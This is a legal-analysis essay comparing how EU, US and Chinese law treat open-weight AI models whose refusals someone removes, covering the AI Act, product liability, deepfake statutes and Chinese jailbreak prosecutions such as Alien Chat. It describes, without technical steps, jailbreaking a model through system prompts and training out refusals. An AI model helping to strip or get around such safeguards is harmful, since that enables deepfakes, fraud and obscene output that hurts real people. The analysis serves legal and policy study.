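Suppose a company publishes an open-weight image model with a safeguard against undressing people in images, and someone else removes the safeguard. The company's own purpose was lawful, so its legal position depends largely on whether that person made a "significant technical modification", a phrase the regulation does not define.

The phrase could refer to the kind of change, in which case editing a model's weights would count as significant and the company would not be responsible for what the edited copy produces. It could also refer to the effort involved. Removing refusals takes little effort, so the company would then have to plan for it. Recital 12 uses the same phrase to limit which ways of circumventing safeguards a provider must anticipate.

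The first reading is more natural, since someone who edits the weights has changed the model itself. A user who gets around the safeguards with a clever prompt clearly hasn't modified the model, and neither has one who changes a setting. The original release of Stable Diffusion, for example, had a separate filter for sexual images that users could turn off by changing a line or two of code. A developer that relied on such a filter today would take a serious risk. The argument for the second reading will get stronger as the software for removing safeguards improves. If a single click removes a model's refusals, a court may see little difference between that and changing a setting.

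The company could also argue that it published a model, while the ban covers AI systems. Under the AI Act, a model is a component that becomes a system only when something else is added, such as a user interface. A file of weights alone fits this description of a model better than a download that includes a ready-to-run program. But recital 12 mentions open-source releases in a passage on how providers should respond to misuse, so legislators evidently expected the ban to cover some of these releases.

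The regulation requires less of an open-weight developer after release. The developer's corrective measures need only be reasonable given its "release and distribution strategy (such as open-source releases)". For example, the developer can strengthen the next version and report modified copies to hosting sites.

AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) proposed exempting providers from liability when others misused or jailbroke their systems, if the providers had taken appropriate precautions and the systems did not explicitly facilitate sexual deepfakes. The German advocacy group published it in April, before the final text. The final text goes some way towards this proposal, but providers are expected to have safeguards that match the state of the art and demonstrably work. A developer that had kept the relevant images out of its training data could meet that standard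 more easily than one that relied on refusals.

The stranger is in a weaker position than the company. They deliberately removed the safeguards, so if the copy readily produces the prohibited images, both conditions are likely to be met, even if the stranger describes the copy as a general-purpose system. The stranger would still have to count as a provider, and it is uncertain whether hobbyists do.

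### Altering a high-risk system

The AI Act has stricter rules for high-risk systems, such as recruitment software and some medical devices. Under Article 25, another person or company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if they:

- put their own name or trademark on one that is already on the market
- make a substantial modification to one, and it remains high-risk
- change the intended purpose of some other system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

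A modification is substantial if the original provider did not plan for it in its conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements) and it affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose. If an employer bought recruitment software that refuses to consider applicants' ethnicity and trained that refusal out, the employer would almost certainly become the provider. A firm that uses a general-purpose system to build a tool for ranking applicants also becomes a provider, whether or not it removed any safeguards, because it has given the system a new purpose.

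The original provider then stops being the provider of that system. Under the amended article, it must still give the new provider technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and technical access for testing. It can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. An open-weight developer could do this with one sentence on the download page.

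The rule for companies that supply components is more awkward for open-weight developers because it requires a written agreement between the supplier and the provider of the high-risk system. The exemption for free and open-source tools doesn't cover general-purpose AI models. Read literally, the rule requires a developer to have an agreement with companies it may never have heard of. A licence with good documentation might be enough, though the regulation doesn't say so.

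These duties are not yet in force. The omnibus postponed them to December 2027 for systems used in areas such as employment and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, criticises the delay in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) because it leaves people without important protections for longer.

Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, argues that duties should follow control. He writes that once a developer releases a model's weights, the burden shifts to whoever deploys it. That makes sense for recruitment software, where the employer chooses the purpose. It is less convincing for refusals that users can remove, because foreseeability is another of his principles and he accepts that developers can foresee people adapting their models to write malware.

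### American laws on intimate images

The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent. It covers "digital forgeries", meaning images made with AI or other software that a reasonable person could not tell from real ones. The maximum prison sentence is two years for images of adults and three for images of children. For a forged image of an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended or caused harm and that the image is not a matter of public concern.

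The Act makes it an offence to publish an intimate image, so it doesn't apply to removing an image model's safeguards and uploading the weights, even if it is predictable that people will use the model to make such images.

Some state laws go further. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits developing or distributing an AI system with the "sole intent" of producing child sexual abuse material or unlawful sexual deepfakes. The ban is narrow because the intent must be "sole". It might cover a nudification app, but the maker of a general-purpose image model without safeguards could point to many other uses.

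California's AB 621, which took effect the same month, depends less on the tool's purpose. It allows civil claims against anyone who knowingly facilitates, or recklessly aids, the creation or disclosure of sexual deepfakes without consent. It also covers companies that keep supplying a deepfake pornography service after receiving evidence of what it does. A modifier who ignored repeated reports that people were using their model to make such deepfakes could be at risk, but a claimant would still have to connect the modifier to the images.

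For some services, state law requires a safeguard that a modifier may have removed. California's SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. An operator can build its product on a model without refusals, but it has to add that protection back.

### China's rules on content and labels

China places its content duties mainly on service providers. Article 4 of the Interim Measures prohibits both providers and users of a service from generating content such as pornography, incitement to subversion and promotion of terrorism. A company that runs a modified copy of a model for the public therefore has to prevent the kinds of output that the original model may have refused to produce.

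China bans the malicious removal of one kind of safeguard, the labels that identify AI-generated content. Its labelling rules, in force since September 2025, require providers to add visible labels to some AI-generated content and hidden ones to the file's metadata. Article 10 prohibits any organisation or individual from maliciously deleting, altering, forging or hiding these labels, or from supplying tools or services for doing so.

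This rule covers hobbyists as well as companies, but it protects labels on content, not a model's refusals. If someone removed the code that adds labels from an image generator and published the modified version, a regulator might call it a tool for hiding labels, though the modifier could reply that its images never had labels to hide.

A modifier who only uploads weights could also be liable under Article 287-2 of China's Criminal Law. It punishes people who knowingly give technical support to others committing crimes online, if the circumstances are serious. A general awareness that someone might misuse the model may not be enough to meet the knowledge requirement.

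### The Alien Chat prosecution

In the best-known Chinese case about overriding a model's restrictions, the developers used system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) and did not change the weights. Their companion app, Alien Chat, charged users to talk to AI characters. According to the trial judgment, as reported in Yangtse Evening Post's *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判* (2026), they connected the app to a foreign language model in 2023, then wrote and edited the model's system prompts to break through its moral limits so that it could keep producing obscene content.

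The app had about 116,000 registered users, of whom 24,000 paid, and it took in more than 3.6 million yuan in membership fees. Police sampled 12,495 chats from 150 paying users and classified 3,618 (29%) as obscene. The obscene chats involved 141 of the 150 users.

Police arrested two of the developers in April 2024 after a user complained. In September 2025 a Shanghai district court convicted them of producing obscene materials for profit and sentenced one to four years in prison and the other to 18 months. On 3 December 2026 the Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court changed the offence to producing and disseminating obscene materials for profit but upheld the sentences. Beijing News reported the appeal ruling in *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变* (2026), citing a defendant's family, and a defence lawyer gave Yangtse Evening Post the same account.

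Overriding the limits was not an offence in itself. According to Beijing News, it was a main reason the trial court treated the developers as producers of the chats, although the model wrote them and users prompted them. The authorities had trouble settling on a charge. Police first investigated illegal use of information networks, and prosecutors later charged only dissemination. The trial court convicted the developers of production, and the appeal court combined the two.

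A court in Yuyao, Zhejiang province, gave fuller reasons in a similar case, reported in Legal Daily's *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026). Six people had jailbroken a model and used it to build a paid service that generated more than 370,000 still images. The court gave them sentences ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months, and none appealed.

The defendants argued that users chose the characters and typed the requests. The court replied that users could act only within a framework the defendants had built, so the defendants had real control over the output. The judge said that generative models usually come with safety filters and are not criminal tools in themselves, but that the defendants had turned this one into a tool for producing obscene material.

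Neither decision binds Chinese courts, but the reasoning suggests how they might treat open weights. It favours an original developer that built in safeguards, because the judge blamed those who broke through them. Anyone who sells a service on a modified copy would be at risk, since they control the product and profit from it. The reasoning applies much less clearly to someone who uploads modified weights for free, because that person does not control what others generate and both convictions were for offences committed for profit.

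### A researcher and a hobbyist

None of the three regimes prohibits a researcher from removing an open-weight language model's refusals on a university computer to study how they work, then publishing a paper without the weights. The AI Act excludes systems and models developed solely for scientific research, and China's Interim Measures don't cover such work either. The researcher's main legal risk is breaching a licence like Llama 3.2's, though Meta would have little reason to sue.

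Testing an image model is riskier, because the output may be illegal. To find out whether removing safeguards lets a model produce child sexual abuse material, a tester might have to create some. Recital 13 of the European Union's regulation accepts legitimate red-teaming (testing by simulated misuse) to check compliance with the ban, but only where national law provides a defence. US federal law has no general exemption for such tests, so a researcher there can't safely run them, even with good intentions. For images of adults, a European researcher could work with volunteers who explicitly consented.

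A hobbyist who uploads the result takes a different risk depending on what the copy does.

| What the hobbyist publishes for free | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model without refusals, for general use | Usually lawful | Lawful | Probably lawful |
| Ready-to-run image system that readily undresses real people | Prohibited if the hobbyist is a provider | No federal ban on the tool; possible claims in California | Possible crime if the hobbyist knowingly helps offenders |
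| Language model built and advertised for breaking into computers | Possible crime | Possible crime if linked to a particular offence | Possible crime |

Most modified copies probably belong in the first row of the table. A language model that no longer refuses requests may help someone plan a cyberattack, but its maker can usually publish it legally unless they design it for crime or knowingly help a criminal.

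The image system is the hardest case under EU law. A hobbyist who gives it away may not be acting commercially, and so may not be placing it on the market. The ban also covers "putting into service", which the Act defines, without mentioning commerce, as supplying a system directly to a deployer for first use or using it oneself for its intended purpose. An anonymous download page fits that definition poorly, particularly when most downloaders are private users, whom the Act does not count as deployers. A hobbyist who gives away nudification software could therefore escape a ban that would clearly apply to a company charging for it.

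## Who pays for harm done with a modified model

When a criminal uses a modified model to harm someone, the victim can sue the criminal but may never find them. The victim will then look to sue the original developer, the modifier, or the company that ran the modified copy. That company is usually the easiest to hold liable, and the case against the original developer is usually weak. The main exception may be physical injury in the EU, where a new directive gives victims a serious argument against developers.

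### The argument from foreseeability

The claim against the original developer has three premises:

1. The developer could foresee that someone would remove the safeguards and that someone would use the result to do harm.
2. Publishing the weights without stronger protection was therefore careless, or made the model a defective product.
3. The release caused the victim's harm.

If all three hold, the developer owes compensation even though it neither removed the refusals nor committed the crime.

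The first premise is hard to dispute, since modifiers publish hundreds of copies without safeguards every month. A developer can reply that it could not foresee this particular modifier or fraud. *Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on liability for AI agents, discusses the view that courts should ask about foreseeability at a general level, because a type of failure can be predictable even when each instance is not. The paper accepts that this helps establish a duty of care but argues that it does not settle how to divide fault among several people. That seems right for modified models, where at least three people made choices that led to the harm.

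For the second premise, the victim has to say what the developer should have done instead. *Operational Agency* (2026) treats how "brittle" or robust safeguards are as evidence of whether a developer took reasonable care. But every developer's trained refusals are brittle, and a court can hardly call a company careless for not using a protection that does not exist. The victim would need to name a precaution that was available, such as testing the model without its refusals, filtering the training data or withholding the weights.

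Some American courts and scholars compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent, although *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that this definition of negligence is debated. Under it, a developer is careless to skip a precaution if:

cost of precaution < reduction in probability of harm × size of harm

Suppose a release has a 2% chance of contributing to $100 million of harm. Filtering the training data would cost $300,000 and cut the chance to 1%, preventing $1 million of harm on average, so skipping the filter would be careless. Withholding the weights would prevent $2 million of harm on average, but if it cost the developer and the public $50 million in lost benefits, publishing would not be careless. These numbers are invented, and real ones would be very uncertain, but the example shows why a victim has a better chance of proving that a developer should have tested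 or filtered than that it should never have published.

The first of three objections to the third premise is that the criminal could have used another model. Many models can write a convincing fake message from a bank, so releasing one more probably made no difference to a fraud victim. This objection is much weaker for the first open-weight model that can do something rare and dangerous.

The developer can also argue that the modifier's decision broke the chain of causation. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* suggests that a developer using this defence in a jailbreak case would have to prove who the user was, that they jailbroke the model, and possibly that the safeguards had been sufficient. Requiring the user's identity seems too strict, since a developer can prove that the weights were altered without knowing who altered them. Having to prove that the safeguards were sufficient is a bigger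 obstacle, because a developer that knew how easily the model's refusals could be removed will struggle to do so.

Finally, the developer can point out that it had no control over the copy when the harm occurred. This would defeat a claim that the developer should have stopped the fraud, but the victim's claim is about the developer's deliberate decision to give up control. Because the developer had no control after publication, the claim can rest only on what it knew, or should have known, on the day it published the model.

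### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* makes manufacturers compensate people for harm from defective products, whether or not the manufacturer was careless. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, a date corrected in May 2026 from 9 December.

Open-weight models that developers put on the EU market before then stay under the 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software was a product. According to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a substantial modification or update after that date may bring an older product under the new rules. A firm that removes the refusals from a 2026 model and sells the result in 2027 could therefore fall under the new directive while the original developer stays under the old one.

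The new directive covers software, however the supplier delivers it, and treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. It does not mention model weights. Recital 13 excludes mere information, such as the content of an e-book or source code, and a developer might argue that a file of numbers is information too. This argument is not very convincing, because people run weights to perform tasks, as they run a program. The directive also covers intangible components, so it could cover weights inside a chatbot even if a court did not regard them as a complete product.

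#### Free software and commercial activity

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. Uploading such software to an open repository does not by itself put it on the market. The directive therefore does not cover a student who posts a model or a hobbyist who posts a modified copy. If a company builds the hobbyist's copy into a paid product, the company, not the hobbyist, can be liable for defects in that copy.

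A free download can still count as commercial, for instance if a company supplies software in return for personal data and uses that data for anything other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. A developer that gives away weights to win customers for its paid cloud service would struggle to claim the exclusion. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) likewise interprets the directive as applying fully to open-weight models in a commercial offering.

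The same paper goes too far in also listing platform hosts among those who would be liable for inadequate safeguards. A distributor is liable only if no responsible company in the EU can be identified and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request. A site like Hugging Face would normally face even this liability only if it let consumers make contracts with traders and gave the impression that it supplied the product itself or controlled the trader.

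If the developer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue its importer or authorised representative in the EU. The representative that the AI Act requires could well qualify. If so, victims have one fewer person to sue when the Act's open-source exemption spares some developers from appointing a representative.

#### What harm counts

Under the directive, only people can claim, not companies. They can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, and the loss of data they don't use for work. Under Recital 24, pure economic loss, meaning money lost without any of these kinds of damage, should not by itself create liability. Somebody who loses their savings to a fraudster therefore has no claim. If the fraud made the victim ill, they could claim for treatment and lost earnings, but probably not for the stolen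 money, since the illness did not cause that loss.

#### Whether removable refusals are a defect

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must take account of reasonably foreseeable use, which includes some misuse. The examples in recital 31 are lapses of concentration by machine operators and the behaviour of children. Both are very different from deliberately removing a safeguard.

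The developer's most natural defence is that the model was not defective when the developer put it on the market, because it still refused harmful requests. The victim would answer that the model was defective from the start because its refusals were easy to remove. If a court accepted this, the developer could not reduce its liability by blaming the modifier or the criminal. Under Article 13 of the European Union's Product Liability Directive, a third party's act does not reduce a manufacturer's liability when a defect also caused the damage. Recital 55 gives the example of an attacker who exploits a security vulnerability.

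Removable refusals differ from a security vulnerability because an attacker exploits a vulnerability against the wishes of the product's owner, while a modifier changes their own copy on purpose. The public probably does not expect a downloadable file to resist the person who downloaded it, in the way it expects a bank's app to resist hackers. A court would therefore probably not treat removable refusals as a defect in most models, but it might if a model gave anyone who edited it a rare ability to cause mass harm.

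If the developer broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the victim suffered, the court also presumes that the product was defective. The AI Act's duty to mitigate systemic risk might be such a requirement. Once the victim has shown that the claim is plausible, the court can order the developer to hand over relevant evidence, which could include tests of the model without its refusals. If the developer failed to disclose them, the court would again presume that the product was defective.

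The developer would get little help from the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time, because researchers have known for years that refusals can be removed. It also cannot rely on a licence that disclaims all liability, because Article 15 makes such terms ineffective against an injured person.

#### Modifications and control

A manufacturer cannot use the "no defect at the time" defence if the defect came from a substantial modification within its control. Control includes other people's changes that the manufacturer "authorises or consents to". The MIT licence expressly permits modification, so on a literal reading a developer that releases a model under it has authorised everyone's changes, including the removal of refusals.

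Under Recital 18, however, a manufacturer does not consent to somebody connecting or adding a component merely by making this technically possible or by not prohibiting it. A licence that grants permission does more than that, so the recital does not settle whether such a licence amounts to consent. But a literal reading would put the heaviest liability on the developers with the most open licences, which is hard to reconcile with the directive's stated aim of not hampering open-source innovation. It makes more sense to ask whether the developer accepted a particular change as part of its own product. A use policy that prohibits removing safety measures, like Llama 3.2's, would help a developer show that it had not accepted their removal, even if it could never enforce the policy.

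Control also includes the ability to supply updates. An open-weight developer cannot update copies that others have downloaded. Recital 51 excludes liability for missing security updates when the manufacturer has no control over supplying or installing them.

A person who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it commercially, is liable as its manufacturer. The directive has no equivalent of the AI Act's one-third rule for computing power. If product safety law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial when it meets two conditions:

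- It changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
- It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

Removing refusals easily meets the second condition if the model can do something dangerous. The first condition could produce an odd result, because a careful developer will predict in its risk assessment that people will remove the refusals, and the modifier could then argue that the change was foreseen and so was not substantial. To avoid this, courts may prefer the looser test in Recital 39, under which a change to the product's risk profile is enough. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* reports that Hacker and Holweg also classify jailbreaking and related interventions as substantial modifications, though they were writing about the AI Act.

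The modifier has a defence if the defect is in a part of the product that the modification did not affect. A company that removed a model's refusals could use this defence against a claim about a security flaw in the original software, but not against one about dangerous answers that the original would have refused to give.

### National laws and the withdrawn AI proposal

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and many will be late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reviewed all 27 in late summer.

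| Progress in late summer 2026 | Member states |
|---|---|
| Complete | 3 (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) |
| Draft law prepared | 12, including Germany, Italy and the Netherlands |
| First steps only | 7, including France, Ireland and Austria |
| No known public progress | 5 (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain) |

The Bundestag has since passed Germany's new product liability law, according to a coalition press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026) gives 8 October as the date of the vote. Austria published a draft in late October but had not sent a bill to parliament in November, according to Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026). Bulgaria's draft had not reached parliament by 27 November and would apply retroactively if it passed late.

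A victim generally cannot rely on a directive against a private company until the country has written it into national law. If a country misses the deadline, its courts would have to keep applying the older national rules, though they should interpret them in line with the directive as far as possible.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 that would have made it easier to prove fault in claims about AI, but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a European Parliament debate in October 2026 in which Socialist and Green members called for new liability rules. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. But the Act regulates companies and gives an injured person no right to compensation. The withdrawal particularly hurts fraud victims,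 who cannot use the Product Liability Directive and have to prove fault under national law.

### American law on altered products

In the United States, a victim would normally sue under state law, either for negligence or for a defective product. Product liability applies only to products, and courts have long held that ideas are not products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on a book about wild mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the book's contents were not a product, but suggested that software might be.

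Recent rulings have been more open to claims about software design. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) describes *Nazario v. ByteDance*, in which a New York trial court allowed product-liability and negligence claims about an algorithm's design to proceed. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal trial court in Florida treated a chatbot app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The court also let a claim proceed against Google as the maker of a component, because the plaintiff alleged that Google had substantially participated in integrating its models into the app. The developer of an open-weight model usually has no part in what others build with it.

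Both rulings came at an early stage of the case, and both concerned companies' own services. Neither decides whether a developer is liable for weights that someone else has altered. The closest precedents are about machines whose owners removed a guard, and several come from New York's highest court:

- In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine, and a worker injured his hand. The court held that the manufacturer was not liable for the design, and that foreseeability does not help the victim when someone deliberately bypasses a built-in safety feature.
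- In *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), a forklift had a removable overhead guard. The court allowed the claim to proceed because the manufacturer might have deliberately made the forklift usable without the guard.
- In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), an employer had removed the guard from a meat grinder. The court held that a manufacturer can be liable for failing to warn about such a danger even if the alteration rules out a claim about the design.

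*Robinson* is the best precedent for an original developer, because someone who trains out a model's refusals deliberately bypasses a safety feature, as the modifier in *Robinson* did. A victim would rely on *Lopez* and argue that a developer that publishes weights under a licence allowing any change has made a product for use with or without its safeguards. The developer could answer that designing weights to be adaptable is different from designing the refusals to be removed.

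The duty to warn in *Liriano* matters less when someone removes safeguards on purpose, because the modifier already knows the danger and the victim never sees the warning. It could matter more when a firm accidentally weakens a model's refusals by training it on the firm's own documents. A developer that knew this could happen and did not say so would have difficulty defending itself in court.

Other states give more weight to foreseeability. In *Soler v. Castmaster* (1984), New Jersey's highest court allowed a claim over an altered machine to go forward if the manufacturer could have foreseen the alteration. A victim's chances of winning could therefore depend heavily on which state's law applied.

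A victim suing for negligence must also overcome the defense that the modifier's and the criminal's choices were what American lawyers call superseding causes, meaning later acts that relieve the defendant of liability. Under a widely cited rule in the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of American law by a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, a third party's crime does not excuse the defendant if the likelihood of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct negligent. This rule supports the argument from foreseeability, but only after the victim has shown that publishing was careless.

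Victims who lost only money also face an obstacle in the United States, because product liability generally covers injuries and damaged property, and most states limit negligence claims for purely financial losses between strangers. American law therefore excludes much the same fraud claims as recital 24 does in the EU.

#### American statutes and proposals

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It leaves other defences in place, including those about causation and foreseeability, so an original developer can still argue that whoever modified the model is responsible.

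The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal claim against their developers. A deployer that substantially modified a system could be liable as if it were the developer. This rule would fit a company that removes a model's refusals and sells access to it, but it would leave open who is liable when a hobbyist modifies the model and a deployer uses it without further changes.

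Other proposals would protect developers. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes shielding developers that join a private oversight scheme from tort claims over users' misuse of their models. These developers would still have to meet their statutory duties. *The Open-Weight Paradox* reports that Wong, of the R Street Institute, proposed broad liability shields for lower-risk open-source models, such as educational tools.

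### China's fault rules and the Ultraman cases

China's Civil Code generally makes people pay for harm they cause through fault (Article 1165). Someone who helps another person commit a wrong shares the liability (Article 1169). An online service provider also shares it if the provider knows or should know that a user is infringing someone's rights and fails to take necessary measures (Article 1197). The Code also makes producers liable for defective products without proof of fault, but China's Product Quality Law describes products as things made or processed for sale, which fits a free download poorly.

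Two cases about Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, show how Chinese courts have applied fault-based liability to AI services. They concern copyright, so they are only a rough guide to claims over fraud or injury.

The Hangzhou case is closer to one involving a modified model. According to China IP Law Update's *Hangzhou Internet Court*, the defendant's platform offered image generation, online model training and LoRA add-ons. Users uploaded pictures of Ultraman and trained add-ons that generated more of them. CMS's *Shanghai Xinchuanghua Cultural Development v Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology* dates the first judgment to 25 September 2024, and the appeal court upheld it that December.

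The Hangzhou Internet Court held the platform liable for contributory infringement because, according to Song and Wang, the platform knew or should have known that its users were infringing copyright and did not take effective action to prevent it. Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) reports that, on appeal, the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court found that the platform had constructive knowledge of the infringing training, meaning that it should have known. The courts did not hold that hosting user-trained models is unlawful in itself.

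The remedy was also limited. The court awarded the claimant 30,000 of the 300,000 yuan it had asked for and rejected its unfair competition claim, according to Hogan Lovells. The platform had to remove the infringing images and models. But the court refused to order it to delete everything related to Ultraman, because users could lawfully use the character for study, research and personal enjoyment, according to Mondaq's *Landmark Ruling on AI-Generated Content and Copyright Infringement in China*.

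In the Guangzhou case, decided in February 2024, the court treated the operator of an image service as an infringer in its own right. Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026) reports that the operator had violated the rights to reproduce and adapt the Ultraman images, and had to block such images and pay 10,000 yuan. According to Mondaq's *Guangzhou Court Makes Landmark Decision on AIGC Copyright Infringement*, the operator had argued that the images depended on users' prompts, which it could not control. The service also ran on another company's model, which the operator had not trained. A deployer of a modified copy should therefore not expect to escape liability by blaming the model's developer or its users.

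A platform can avoid liability if it takes reasonable steps. Chambers reports that in November 2025 a Shanghai court held a user liable for infringing copyright in a character called Medusa but cleared the AI platform. The platform had a complaints procedure and intellectual property terms in its user agreement, and there was no evidence of fault on its part.

The Hangzhou reasoning fits a site that hosts modified copies better than it fits the original developer, which cannot take them down. It fits even a hosting site only partly, because the harm is harder to see. Anyone could recognise Ultraman in a picture on the platform, but a hosting site cannot tell from a page advertising a model without refusals that somebody is using the model to defraud pensioners.

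### A fraud victim sues three defendants

Suppose a company publishes a model's weights in January 2027 to attract cloud customers. A hobbyist removes the model's refusals and uploads the modified copy for free. Another company runs that copy as a paid "uncensored" chatbot, and a fraudster uses it to pose as a bank and cheat a retired teacher out of €40,000. The police never find the fraudster, so the teacher sues the other three. The facts are the same for each place in the table.

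| Defendant | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer | No claim under the directive for lost money; weak claim under national fault law | Very weak, because of the financial loss, the alteration and the fraudster's crime | Weak, because the teacher must prove fault and causation |
| Modifier | Outside the directive as a hobbyist; possible fault claim if the copy was aimed at fraud | Possible if the modifier knowingly helped the fraudster | Possible if the modifier knowingly helped the fraudster |
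| Company running the copy | Best of the three, under national fault law | Possible if it knew about the fraud and kept helping | Best of the three, especially if it ignored warning signs |

In the EU, the result depends on the country. French law allows claims for almost any loss caused by someone's fault, including financial loss. German law generally protects people's bodies, property and similar rights against carelessness. The teacher would therefore usually need to show that a defendant broke a law meant to protect victims or intentionally caused the loss in an immoral way.

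In the United States, the teacher's best chance is to show that the company knew about the fraud. If other victims had complained about the same account and the company kept it open, a court might hold it liable for assisting the fraud. Knowing only that criminals favor uncensored chatbots would probably not be enough.

In China, the company has content duties under the Interim Measures, and failing to meet them would help the teacher prove fault. The company is also unlikely to have completed the CAC's filing with a model that refused nothing, so it was probably operating unlawfully. The teacher would still have to show that the company's failure to meet its content duties caused the loss. The company could argue that even the original model would have written the message, because a polite message from a bank looks harmless.

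That argument helps all three defendants in every jurisdiction, because if the original model would have written the same messages, removing its refusals did not cause the loss. In that case, the teacher should have sued over the chatbot's lack of monitoring.

The legal position changes if the modified copy helps someone attack a hospital with ransomware and a patient is injured because treatment stops. In the EU, the patient, but not the hospital, can sue the original developer under the directive. The patient would have to prove that the removable refusals were a defect that caused the injury, but the criminal's involvement would no longer reduce the developer's liability. In the United States, the financial-loss rule would no longer be an obstacle, but *Robinson* and the rules on superseding causes would be. In China, the patient would still have to prove that the developer was at fault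 unless a court treated the weights as a product.

### Control and irrevocable release

In *Responsibility follows control* (dri.es), the founder of the web publishing software Drupal argues that people should answer for the choices they control. Developers control training, testing and release, product builders control what a model can access and do, and users control deliberate misuse. On this view, several people may share responsibility for one incident. The law is mostly consistent with this view. The EU directive treats commercial modifiers as manufacturers, and the Hangzhou courts looked at what the platform could have known and prevented.

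This approach makes those who could still have prevented the harm pay for it, but it works badly when they are anonymous. If the modifier is known only by a username and the fraudster runs the model at home, the victim gets no compensation. The dri.es essay also concedes that if a model made catastrophe much easier, its release could be the last point at which anyone had meaningful control.

The opposing view is that a developer that releases a model it cannot recall should pay for foreseeable harm. The developer chose to publish the model, gains reputation and customers by publishing it, and is the only party that could have tested the weights beforehand. It is also usually easier to find and better able to pay. Stanciuc reports that Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, made a similar case about AI companies in general in the October debate, comparing a harmful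 model to a phone charger that explodes. The comparison fits a model that causes harm as released better than one that someone has modified.

If developers of open-weight models had to pay for all foreseeable harm, they would withhold even models that did far more good than damage, because they receive only a small part of the benefit. Most of it goes to researchers, businesses and users who pay nothing. Developers also could not spread the cost among customers through the price, because the models are free to download. *Acting with AI* warns that without a way to divide fault, either victims go without compensation or developers face unpredictable liability.

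The two views overlap because the developer chooses whether to release the model. A developer should pay if it made that choice carelessly, for example by publishing a model with a rare and dangerous ability without testing what it could do once its refusals were removed. It should not pay for a fraud that many other models could have assisted.

The private-governance proposal's full shield would weaken this incentive at the one point where an open-weight developer still has control. A milder option discussed in the same proposal is a rebuttable presumption in the developer's favour. For open weights, the law could presume that a developer took reasonable care if it ran a tampering test and published the results, and let the victim try to prove otherwise. Wong's tiers would work better if they depended on a model's abilities rather than its purpose, since a modifier can change the purpose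 of an educational tool in an afternoon.

Liability is also a poor deterrent for the worst cases. A company cannot pay out more than it owns, so a $500 billion lawsuit deters a developer with $1 billion in assets no more than a $1 billion lawsuit does. Williams and colleagues also warn that clarifying tort law may not be enough to address the risks of modification.

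## How each regime is enforced

A regulator can act before a model has hurt anyone, and it can ask for things that an injured person rarely gets, such as access to the model. But it needs a duty to enforce and somebody to enforce it against. In all three regimes, the authorities can act against a domestic company that runs a modified copy as a service. They can do less about a foreign laboratory, and very little about someone who modifies a model anonymously.

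| | EU | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main enforcers | AI Office for general-purpose models, national authorities for most AI systems | CAC and its local offices | State attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission |
| Strongest measure | Withdrawal or recall of a model | Suspending or blocking a service | Court order |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 10 million yuan under the Cybersecurity Law | $1 million per violation under California's SB 53 |

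### The AI Office's powers

Since 2 August 2026, the EU has had four powers over providers of general-purpose AI models. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes the first three as steps of increasing severity, with fines to back them up:

1. The AI Office can demand documents and information (Article 91).
2. It can test a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents are not enough or its scientific panel warns of a systemic risk (Article 92).
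3. The Commission can ask a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93).
4. The Commission can fine the provider (Article 101).

Article 93 only lets the Commission "request" these measures, but the Commission can fine a provider that ignores the request. A provider can also offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them binding. For example, an open-weight developer might commit to testing its next model with its refusals removed before publishing the weights.

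The limit on fines works as follows:

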